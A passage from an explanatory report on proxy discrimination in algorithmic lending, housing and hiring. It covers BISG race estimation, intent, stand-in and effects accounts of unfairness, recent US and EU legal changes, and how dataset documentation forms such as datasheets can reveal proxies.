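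The usual way to estimate race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname with their address. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2% of everyone in group B and 0.5% of everyone in group A. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for group B and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for group A, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.2), or about 86%. The method assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Auditors estimate gender from first names.

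The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described BISG in a white paper, and lenders took that as tacit permission to use it. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that firms mostly test for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, though the law covers other attributes. Another said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, some lenders may stop testing.

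Wrong guesses can distort a measured gap in either direction, as in the eight-loan example, and they also make proxies harder to find. In Sharma's example, an estimator assigns a probability of 0.9 to every true member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. A region that is really 95% group members then appears to be 86%, so the test misses it when B is 19 and the base rate is 50%. An auditor can compensate by lowering the threshold to 86%.

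That correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. BISG uses people's addresses to guess their race, so an auditor who uses it to test whether postcode is a proxy for race is partly comparing postcode with itself. This makes postcode, the most familiar proxy, one of the hardest to test with BISG, the most familiar source of race estimates. Coots and colleagues, who used BISG themselves, cite research suggesting that it can make racial disparities look considerably smaller than they are.

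### The dispute over collecting the data

Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), compare estimation with two other ways of getting group data. Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate answers, but many people decline. Paying someone to label photographs or texts fills in every row, but it is expensive and can't work for attributes that a photograph doesn't show, such as sexual orientation. Estimation is cheap and therefore common, but it assigns people a race, often without their knowledge, using only census categories. BISG groups all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, which can hide the problems of smaller groups among them.

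A test for bias may need data on how others see a person's race, even if the person's own description is more accurate. The two can differ, and people who discriminate act on what they see. An auditor of software that analyses faces, for example, may learn more from labels based on appearance.

The argument for collecting demographic data is that harm can go unnoticed without it. Early in the Covid pandemic, many American states and localities left race out of their records of cases. Andrus and Villeneuve say that, until the data improved, this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Companies have a more self-interested reason not to look for discrimination, since finding it without a plan to fix it can expose them to lawsuits.

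But a list of people's race, religion or sexual orientation is also useful to anyone who wants to discriminate against them, and government agencies increasingly ask companies for data. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because others can sometimes work out who they are. Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. The US government built PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation, but in March 2020 it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. People who expect any of this may withhold the information. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it.

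Andrus and Villeneuve don't rule out collecting the data, but they want organisations to state a specific and limited use, protect what they hold, and ask people again later whether they still agree. They also point out that interviews and small samples can uncover unequal treatment without a large database. These methods suit an organisation that wants to know whether it has a problem, but a few dozen interviews can't reveal that a value shared by 1% of customers is a proxy.

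The audit of DUO used group counts from Statistics Netherlands instead of individual records, but this worked because DUO's profile had only three criteria. A credit model with 25 yes-or-no features can sort people into more than 33 million combinations, most of which would contain too few people for a statistics office to release the counts.

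## When is the use of a proxy unfair or unlawful?

A statistical test can show that a feature reveals people's group, but not whether a rule that uses the feature is wrong. There are three main accounts of what makes such a rule wrong. On the intent account, it is wrong if somebody chose it to disadvantage a group. On the stand-in account, which follows Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy, it is wrong if the feature predicts the outcome only because it reveals who belongs to the group. On the effects account, it is wrong if it leaves one group worse off without a good enough justification, whatever anyone intended.

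### One postcode rule, three verdicts

The bank with the eight loans decided to lend only in the North, which left group B with fewer loans. Whether that was wrong depends on how and why the bank adopted the rule, as three hypothetical cases show.

In the first, the facts are the same as in the loan table. The algorithm picked postcode, and nobody at the bank was thinking about race. Postcode also predicts repayment within each group, since the only group A borrower in the South defaulted and the only group B borrower in the North repaid. There is therefore nothing wrong with the postcode rule under the intent and stand-in accounts. But the bank could have lent to everyone in the North and to southerners who earn at least 40,000. That rule gets all eight borrowers right instead of seven, and it approves half of group B instead of a quarter. (Eight borrowers are far too few to rely on, but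 a real bank could make the same comparison with thousands.) Under the effects account, the postcode rule is wrong because the bank has no good reason to prefer it to this alternative.

In the second story, a manager picks the rule to keep group B out. But a big employer in the South has closed, southerners of both groups have become less likely to repay, and no fairer rule predicts repayment as well. A banker with no wish to exclude group B might have chosen the same rule, so its use is objectionable only on the intent account.

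In the third story, the algorithm picks the rule again, but within each group northerners and southerners repay equally often. Members of group B repay less often because other lenders overcharge them, and most of them live in the South. Postcode therefore helps the bank predict repayment only because it indicates race. Suppose also that no fairer rule predicts repayment as well.

| Story behind the rule | Intent | Stand-in | Effects |
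|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's choice, and a fairer rule works better | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Manager's choice, made to exclude group B | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Algorithm's choice, and postcode only reveals race | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable, if accuracy is a good enough reason |

The intent account explains why people blame the manager and not the honest banker. It also gives a reason to worry about the manager's rule even while the rule is accurate, since someone who wants to keep group B out will probably keep it after the South recovers. But a learning algorithm has no motives, so the account hardly applies to most automated decisions. Intent also makes no difference to whether Borrower 5 gets the loan, since he would have repaid but is refused in all three stories.

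The stand-in account fits the third story best. Anyone who objects to a bank marking people down for their race has the same reason to object when the bank does it through a postcode that carries no other useful information. But the word "only" makes the account too narrow. If southerners were even slightly worse risks for some other reason, the account would allow the postcode, although nearly all of its effect would still come from race. A more workable version would object only to the part of a feature's weight that comes from the difference between the groups, such as the 12 extra points in the savings example.

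The effects account is about what happens to the applicants, and an auditor can check much of that with figures. But somebody has to decide what counts as a justification. In the third story, the bank can say that it must avoid losses. Group B can answer that other lenders unfairly charged it higher interest, and that it is now being disadvantaged again because of that unfairness. Prince and Schwarcz worry about cases like this one because a firm can defend its use of a proxy by showing that the proxy predicts accurately.

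### Treatment and impact in American law

American law relies mainly on the intent account, through disparate treatment, and the effects account, through disparate impact. No general rule corresponds to the stand-in account, so a bank in the third story would probably defeat both kinds of claim.

A borrower can prove disparate treatment even if the lender never admits to it. Courts can infer a motive from circumstances, such as a sudden change of policy just as members of a minority start to apply, or a stated reason that turns out to be false. But a lender can know about an unequal effect without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law, finding that legislators had passed it despite its effect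 on women, not because of it. If a court applied this reasoning to the bank, the bank could discover the gap its postcode rule causes, keep the rule, and still not be liable for disparate treatment.

Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about high-school diploma requirements. A claim against a lender usually has three steps. First, the borrower shows that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the borrower can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need as well with a less unequal effect. In the first postcode story, the borrower would point to the gap in approvals, the bank would answer that postcode predicts repayment, and the borrower would win by pointing to the rule that adds income.

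In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies have since shifted much of their civil-rights work to intentional discrimination.

### Proxies in the July 2025 memo

Three months later, the Attorney General told federal agencies how anti-discrimination law applies to organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice memo, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), treats a neutral-looking criterion as a legally problematic proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or adopts it to advantage or disadvantage people because of such a characteristic.

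The memo gives three examples of potentially unlawful proxies. A university might require job applicants to show "cultural competence" or "lived experience" in a way that really assesses their race. An organisation might recruit in certain places mainly because of who lives there. A programme might ask applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome, and favour people whose obstacles are closely tied to race or sex. Organisations that do these things could lose their grants.

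All three examples concern efforts to include minorities, whereas most research on proxies concerns rules that exclude them. A strict version of the intent account treats both the same way. Suppose our bank offered cheap loans in the South to reach group B. It would be choosing a postcode for its racial makeup, just as the manager did in the second story. The argument for treating the two cases alike is that the law protects individuals, and a northerner who misses out on a cheap loan has done nothing to deserve it. The argument against is that the manager wanted to exclude people, while the bank wants to reach people whom lenders have neglected. The bank's offer would also be open to Borrower 8, who is in group A and lives in the South.

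The Department of Justice doesn't treat every such criterion as unlawful. It suggests that organisations write down a legitimate reason for any criterion that might correlate with race or sex, and check neutral criteria for "proxy effects" before using them. These suggestions aren't binding. An organisation that follows them may need data on people's race, or estimates of it, to find out which of its criteria are proxies.

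### The 2026 credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the act, also referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that test in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them from opponents. In April 2026 it adopted the rule as proposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

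The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the reasons on both sides. The bureau relies mainly on the act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the results of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act contains no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, took the effects test from congressional committee reports rather than the act itself.

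Opponents replied that the phrase "on the basis of" comes from *Griggs*, which the Supreme Court had decided only three years before Congress passed the credit act. A 1976 Senate report said that courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans and has no wording about results. The CFPB answered that this section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if disparate-impact claims didn't exist, and that the credit act has no comparable provision.

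That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a law can allow these claims without explicit wording, so the dispute comes down to context, which is harder to settle. Opponents also pointed to the act's section on punitive damages, where one factor is how far a lender's violation was intentional. They argued that Congress must have expected some violations to be unintentional. The CFPB thinks the phrase may refer only to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and the few appeals courts that have accepted disparate impact under the credit act said little about its text.

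The two sides also disagree about what disparate impact does in practice. The CFPB fears that lenders who want to avoid lawsuits will watch the racial results of their policies and adjust those policies because of race, which it thinks may conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also fears that the risk of a lawsuit discourages new products, including AI models that could help lenders extend credit to more people. Opponents said that the bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their customers by race, and that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

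The opponents' last point is their strongest about proxies. Nobody meant any harm in the first and third postcode stories, so under the CFPB's reading the act doesn't apply to them. The new official commentary keeps liability only where neutral criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and somebody designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of those characteristics. This wording closely follows the Attorney General's memo. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes for people with poor access to loans. Our bank therefore couldn't reserve cheap loans for group B or safely use a postcode to reach that group.

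Lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check for disparities. The bureau declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether statistics alone could prove disparate treatment. That unresolved question matters to a lender that builds many candidate models and picks one that narrows the gap between groups. If the fairer model is also more accurate, the lender can defend its choice without mentioning race, but if it is slightly less accurate, someone could argue that the lender chose it to favour a group.

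### The lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May 2026, in the federal court in Washington. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for lawyers that criticizes the rule, the alliance argues that the rule contradicts the act. The alliance also challenges how the CFPB made the rule, including the 32-day comment period, an allegedly weak analysis of costs and benefits, and the acting director's authority to issue the rule. It didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

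Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* covers the October case. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil-rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, whose members work in neighbourhoods that lenders have neglected. As Rouzer explains, they filed in Massachusetts and are challenging the end of disparate impact, the limits on special credit programmes, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the judges can decide for themselves whether the CFPB has read the act correctly.

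The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against some lenders, explained in August why it was dropping disparate-impact claims, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The FTC makes the same argument about the act's wording and adds several others. It argues that nearly every policy affects some groups differently, so an agency that can sue over unequal effects can sue almost anyone. It also says that a company that settles such a case looks racist to the public, even if nobody there meant to discriminate. Finally, it objects that where lenders hold no data on race, investigators rely on BISG, a "dodgy" method that estimates race from surnames and addresses.

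The complaint about BISG has some merit because of the errors described in the previous section. The complaint that nearly everything has unequal effects is weaker, because showing an unequal effect is only the first of three steps in a disparate impact claim. The FTC says that the business-need defence gives companies little protection in practice, but that would be a reason to strengthen the defence as well as a reason to drop the claims. It also objects that disparate impact matters only where there is no evidence of intent, but people who accept the effects account see this as the purpose of the claim.

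The FTC will still sue over disparate treatment under the credit act, and says it can look for a hidden motive behind a neutral policy. The commission voted 2–0 for the statement. According to an FTC press release, it also agreed to loosen some of the obligations it had imposed on two car-dealer groups and one individual in earlier cases based on statistics. Free Press, an advocacy group that had opposed the policy, argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the credit act does give the FTC power to bring disparate-impact claims. Courts are now considering the same question in the two CFPB cases.

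### What survives

Agencies can change their own regulations and stop enforcing a law, but they can't repeal it. In 2015, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. As NCLC points out, that act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans as well as sales and rentals. So if a bank refused someone a mortgage because of a postcode rule, that person could still sue over the rule's effects. To sue over a car loan refused for the same reason, they would have to rely on a state law or find a court that rejects the CFPB's reading of the credit act.

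The housing department, HUD, wants to let judges decide how disparate impact claims work. In January it proposed to repeal its 2013 regulations on these claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that repeal would leave tenants' and buyers' rights in place but make them harder to enforce. HUD had already told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

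Employment law has changed in a similar way. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, so agencies can't deny that the claim exists. But DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) interprets it narrowly. It concludes that the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. This makes disparate impact a way of finding hidden intent, which brings it close to the intent account. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's client note, warns that the opinion isn't binding law and that employers can still lose such cases. The federal employment commission has nevertheless prepared to withdraw its own disparate-impact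 guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws, and notes that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be illegal under state law. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California legislators passed a bill that would let the state enforce fair-lending and housing law more actively. National lenders may therefore have to keep testing their models for unequal effects, even though federal agencies are unlikely to ask for the results.

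### A tenant-screening score

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* shows how people can use the Fair Housing Act and state law to challenge an algorithm. SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict how reliable a tenant will be. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a record of paying previous landlords on time and a housing voucher, a form of public assistance that pays much of the rent. When she applied for a flat, the landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score and told her that it didn't accept appeals. Louis and others sued in 2022.

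The plaintiffs objected to the score's use of credit history and debts unrelated to renting, both of which tend to count against Black and Hispanic applicants. They also objected because it ignored housing vouchers, which greatly reduce the rent a tenant has to pay each month. They claimed that the score had an unjustified effect on Black and Hispanic applicants who used vouchers, and that it broke Massachusetts law, which protects people who receive housing assistance.

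Only the effects account supports a claim like this. The plaintiffs didn't have to show that SafeRent wanted to exclude anyone, and credit history is probably informative about a person's finances whatever their race. Their best argument was that a fairer score was easy to imagine, since a company predicting whether the landlord will get paid has good reason to count the voucher.

SafeRent argued that it couldn't be liable because landlords make the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let the main housing claims go ahead. The Justice Department and HUD, under the Biden administration, had filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs' reading of the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled in 2024, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless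 outside experts had checked the scoring model for fairness.

### Electricity meters in a Roma district

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, and an organisation can hardly ever justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in its checks on student grants.

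The leading case on neighbourhoods is *CHEZ*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015. CHEZ, an electricity company, had put the meters in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons six or seven metres above the ground, where customers couldn't read them. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it had raised the meters in the mostly Roma district because people there tampered with them and made illegal connections.

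Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she couldn't check her bills. She wasn't Roma, but the court held that this didn't matter, because a measure aimed at an ethnic group can also harm others who live among them. In the postcode example, borrower 8, a member of group A whom the bank refused for living in the South, could bring a claim on the same basis.

The court left the final decision to a Bulgarian judge but said that if CHEZ had raised the meters for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, this would be direct discrimination, even though the company's rule mentioned only a district. Several facts suggested that it had. CHEZ had reportedly used the practice only in districts known to be Roma, had suggested that Roma people were mostly responsible for the tampering, and had offered little evidence of tampering because it considered the problem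 common knowledge. It had also raised all the meters, including those of customers who had never tampered with theirs, and left them up for years.

If the reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, the judge would have to consider whether the practice was indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud and keeping the supply safe are legitimate aims, but the judge would need to check whether CHEZ could have protected its meters another way, and whether the benefit outweighed the harm to the residents. The court counted the insult as part of that harm, since the high meters marked out a whole district as thieves. None of the three accounts quite captures this insult, because a practice can be degrading even when no one intends an insult and the material effects are small.

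The court doesn't treat every feature that correlates with ethnicity as a proxy. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, since nobody can infer a person's ethnic origin from country of birth alone.

### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Some features are much more closely linked to a protected characteristic. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because of her pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. It was no defence that the employer had been worried about costs rather than about employing a woman.

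Weerts and colleagues build on cases like this in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. They propose that an algorithm discriminates directly if it meets two conditions. The first, proxy capacity, is that a feature or combination of features is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is that the algorithm relies on that link in its decisions.

Postcode in the loan table would pass the test for use but fail the test for capacity, because it identifies the right group for only six borrowers in eight. A borrower would therefore have to claim indirect discrimination, and the bank could try to justify its rule. But in the earlier example, district and home ownership together identified everyone's race exactly. A bank whose model relied on that combination could be guilty of direct discrimination even if it didn't intend to discriminate, and a good business reason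 would not be a defence.

This comes closer to the stand-in account than anything in American law, though the two aren't the same. Pregnancy predicts absence from work directly, not as a stand-in for sex, so it would meet Weerts and colleagues' test for capacity but not Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The framework is also only a proposal, and judges would have to decide how close a link must be to count as inextricable. That decision matters because features that identify a group 95% of the time are much more common than perfect ones.

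### The AI Act's rules on data

Discrimination law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm and complained. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, adds duties for developers that apply earlier. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or help to decide who gets public benefits. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

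Article 10 doesn't set a level at which a correlation becomes unacceptable, so developers will still have to choose a threshold or take one from technical standards. It does address a problem that American lenders also face, which is that the law limits the use of sensitive data to check for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial records, wouldn't work. They must also limit who can see the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

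These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay doesn't affect the law on direct and indirect discrimination, so a European bank that uses a postcode rule can already face a claim over it.

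## What do documentation questions about proxies reveal?

The AI Act will require some developers to examine their data for bias. A developer who didn't make the dataset usually has to rely on what its makers wrote about it. Dataset documentation is a structured record of why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. Since 2018, researchers have published several standard forms for this documentation. Many of the questions on these forms could reveal a proxy, but not all the forms mention proxies by name.

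### Four forms of documentation

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) modeled their datasheets on those used in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset from the reasons for making it to its maintenance. They revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies.

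Data statements serve a similar purpose for language datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present version 3 of the format, which has 17 parts, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. One part describes the people whose speech, signing or writing is in the dataset, and another describes the people who annotated it. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) recount how they developed the previous version with people who build such datasets.

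The Dataset Nutrition Label imitates the label on packaged food. The first version, from 2018, gave every reader the same summary. Chmielinski and colleagues report that data scientists wanted something more specific, because they usually come to a dataset with a particular use in mind. So in the second version, from 2020, the reader picks a use and a kind of prediction, and the label shows alerts for that combination. The third version, from 2022, shows the uses in a grid next to a list of "inference risks", according to Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*. The label also lists high-risk uses.

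Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health data, in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. They address 18 to the people who make datasets and 11 to the people who use them. They settled the list by repeated voting, with 194 people taking part in the first round and 26 debating and voting on the final wording at a two-day meeting.

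| Form | Input proxies | Outcome proxies | Missing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | A question about data that reveals race, health and so on | Questions about how people obtained and checked the data | A question about whether the sample is representative |
| Data statements, version 3 | Details that may give clues | Details of the annotators and their instructions | Demographic descriptions and a section on limitations |
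| Nutrition Label | An alert, if the label's writer adds one | An alert, if the label's writer adds one | A yes-or-no badge on subpopulations, plus any alerts |
| STANDING Together | A request to report "implicit" use of race, sex and similar attributes | Named outright | Named outright |

### Which questions bear on proxies?

Alderman and colleagues recommend that anyone documenting a health dataset explain who chose the labels and how, and identify labels at high risk of bias, for example because of "the use of proxy variables". They give the example of using the cost of care to estimate the need for it, as the health-cost algorithm did.

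Cost became a proxy there only when the algorithm's developers chose it as their label, so it helps that Alderman and colleagues also ask dataset users about proxies. They recommend that users report whether they relied on attributes such as race, sex or economic status "as a feature, proxy, or label". The recommendation covers implicit as well as explicit use, which would include a model that picks up race from chest X-rays.

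Datasheets contain no question about proxies, but several questions come close. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the dataset includes sensitive information, such as "data that reveals racial or ethnic origins". The word "reveals" is broad enough to cover a postcode, but a hurried reader could easily think the question is only about whether there is a column headed "race". They also ask about anything in the data or its collection that might lead to "unfair treatment of individuals or groups".

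For outcome proxies, a datasheet's writer has to say whether each piece of information was observed directly, reported by the person concerned or inferred from something else, and how it was checked. Gebru and colleagues think a datasheet may contain enough information to expose a lack of construct validity, which is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, but they don't offer a datasheet as evidence that a measurement is valid in this sense.

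Data statements never mention proxies either, though some of the details they call for would help a reader find one. McMillan-Major and Bender ask writers to list and justify any keywords and filters they used to select texts. To comply, the makers of C4 would have had to name their borrowed list of obscene words and explain why they trusted it. Similarly, if hardly any annotators of the dataset of offensive posts knew how Black Americans use the n-word among themselves, users could have learned this from a description of the annotators.

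McMillan-Major and Bender also advise against guessing people's gender from their names. If the people in a dataset weren't asked their gender, whoever documents it should cite studies of a larger population, such as surveys of Wikipedia's editors. This avoids assigning a gender to anyone who never stated one. But an auditor can't use population-wide figures to test whether a particular feature in the dataset reveals a person's gender.

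A fifth form, the template in Google's *The Data Cards Playbook*, has the most direct question about input proxies. It has a space to list, column by column, sensitive information that nobody deliberately collected but that "can be inferred using additional methods". A bank could identify an input proxy there by entering "postcode" with "race" beside it.

Alderman and colleagues demand the most detail about missing groups. They ask which groups are absent and why, and how many people are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". They also ask whether gaps in the records differ between groups. For instance, patients who can't afford to travel to hospital may have fewer test results on file.

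### Four questions about an eviction dataset

American courts keep records of disputes between landlords and tenants. Hepburn, of Rutgers University-Newark, calls them "enormously useful" to researchers, activists and policymakers who want to know why renters lose their homes. The Eviction Lab at Princeton has used tens of millions of records to publish a national dataset of evictions going back to 2000. Companies that screen tenants for landlords also use court records.

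Suppose one such company trains a model on 2,000 past tenants, 1,000 in the east of a city and 1,000 in the west. (All the figures are invented.) The features include each tenant's district and landlord. The label is whether the landlord filed an eviction case within two years. A landlord who is thinking of buying the score could put four questions to the company:

1. Which features could reveal a protected attribute, alone or together, and how did you check?
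2. What does the label record, and what is it supposed to stand for?
3. Who is missing, and why?
4. For which uses would your answers be different?

If the landlord asked only whether the dataset contains race, the company could truthfully answer "no". To find out whether other columns reveal race, it needs outside figures. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), one way to look for unfairness is to combine the data with another dataset that has demographic information. Census figures might show that 70% of renters in the east and 20% of those in the west belong to group B. Guessing each tenant's group from the district would then be right for 1,500 of the 2,000 tenants. The landlord column might reveal even more, since some landlords own buildings on only a few streets. If the company hasn't checked, it should write that down.

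The second question shows that the outcome is mismeasured. The company wants to predict who will fail to pay the rent, but its label depends on how landlords respond to missed payments.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fell behind with the rent | 100 | 100 |
| Landlord filed a case | 60 | 20 |
| Lost their home | 15 | 15 |

Landlords in the east file for eviction as soon as rent is late, mostly to get paid sooner. A model trained on filings will therefore rate an eastern tenant as three times as risky as a western one, though equal numbers in the two districts fell behind and equal numbers lost their homes. If groups A and B behave alike and are treated alike within each district, 10% of each group fell behind, but landlords filed against 5.1% of group B and only 3.1% of group A because more of group B lives in the east.

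A yes-or-no question about the label's accuracy would miss all of this, because the court recorded every case correctly. Torres Rodriguez, in *Data feminism to mitigate algorithmic harm in tenant screening*, cites the principle that data are "the products of unequal social relations". Here the label differs because of the habits of eastern landlords, who have the power to file.

The third question concerns people with housing vouchers. The company knows the outcome only for applicants whom a landlord accepted. Suppose voucher holders made up 10% of applicants but 2% of tenants, because landlords turned most of them away. The company could again truthfully answer "yes" if asked whether the dataset includes voucher holders, but there are only 40 of them, which is very few to learn from. And if the company has no column for vouchers, its model can't account for the fact that somebody else pays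 much of their rent. Mary Louis and the other plaintiffs made that complaint about SafeRent's score.

The answers change with the use. A legal-aid office might want the same records to find tenants who will soon need a lawyer. Filings would be a good label, because a tenant needs help once the landlord files, whether or not the rent is late. District would also be useful, since it would direct staff to the right streets. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) did something similar for St. Louis, combining eviction records with information about buildings, owners and neighbourhoods to predict the risk of eviction, so that others could decide which properties to visit. A datasheet stating that the data are "suitable for predicting evictions" would be true for both users but would contain no warning for either.

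Documentation sometimes makes a proxy easy to spot. The column list for Posit Academy's *Evictions in New York (NY)*, a dataset built from Eviction Lab figures, includes one column for the postcode or census tract and another for the racial majority of its residents. Anyone who reads the list can see that an address carries information about race, and can then measure how much.

The dataset's makers could answer "yes" to a datasheet question about whether it identifies subpopulations, but that answer would hide gaps in the same list. An area that is 51% Black gets the same entry as one that is 95% Black, and areas with an Asian majority share the entry "Other/None" with areas that have no majority. The introduction also refers to "the monthly eviction rate", although the columns count filings, not all of which end in eviction.

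### Where a "no" ends the enquiry

The Data Nutrition Project's *TaxBills NYC Dataset (joined.csv)* is the label for a dataset on New York's rent-stabilised flats, where the law limits rent increases. John Krauss created the dataset by using public tax documents to count these flats in each building. The badges at the top of the label are icons that mostly give yes-or-no answers. According to them, the dataset is not about humans and does not identify subpopulations.

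Both badges are accurate, because each row describes a building. Yet the label also has separate alerts for racial and socioeconomic bias, and one of the uses it lists is finding out where gentrification is happening, which is a question about people. In a segregated city, people can infer a good deal about who lives in a building from its address.

Answering "no" to one question on a datasheet could cut short the enquiry into proxies. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" to discourage one-word answers, and most of them end by asking for a description. But they ask whether the dataset relates to people before they ask about subpopulations and sensitive information, and anyone who answers "no" may skip the rest of that part. The makers of a dataset of buildings could answer "no" in good faith and never consider what the addresses reveal about people. They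 would still face the later question about unfair treatment, but nothing on the form would have prompted them to think about addresses by then.

Some questions are even easier to answer without learning anything. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Appendix* (2021) reproduces one from IBM's FactSheets, a form for documenting AI services: "Was the dataset checked for bias?" The screening company could answer "yes" if it had compared its labels with the court's files and found no mistakes. IBM then asks what the makers did to ensure that the data are fair and representative, which is harder to evade.

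### Does documentation work?

Documentation forms have spread faster than evidence about their effects. Gebru and colleagues reported in 2020 that academics were already publishing datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying them out internally. This shows that datasheets were popular, but they may still have changed nothing.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examines what dataset makers document in practice. TEDI stands for Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators, a list of 143 points such as whether the people in the data gave their consent. Each point is a question about the documentation, answered "not applicable", "no", "yes", or "yes, with evidence or justification". A "no" means only that the documentation doesn't mention the point.

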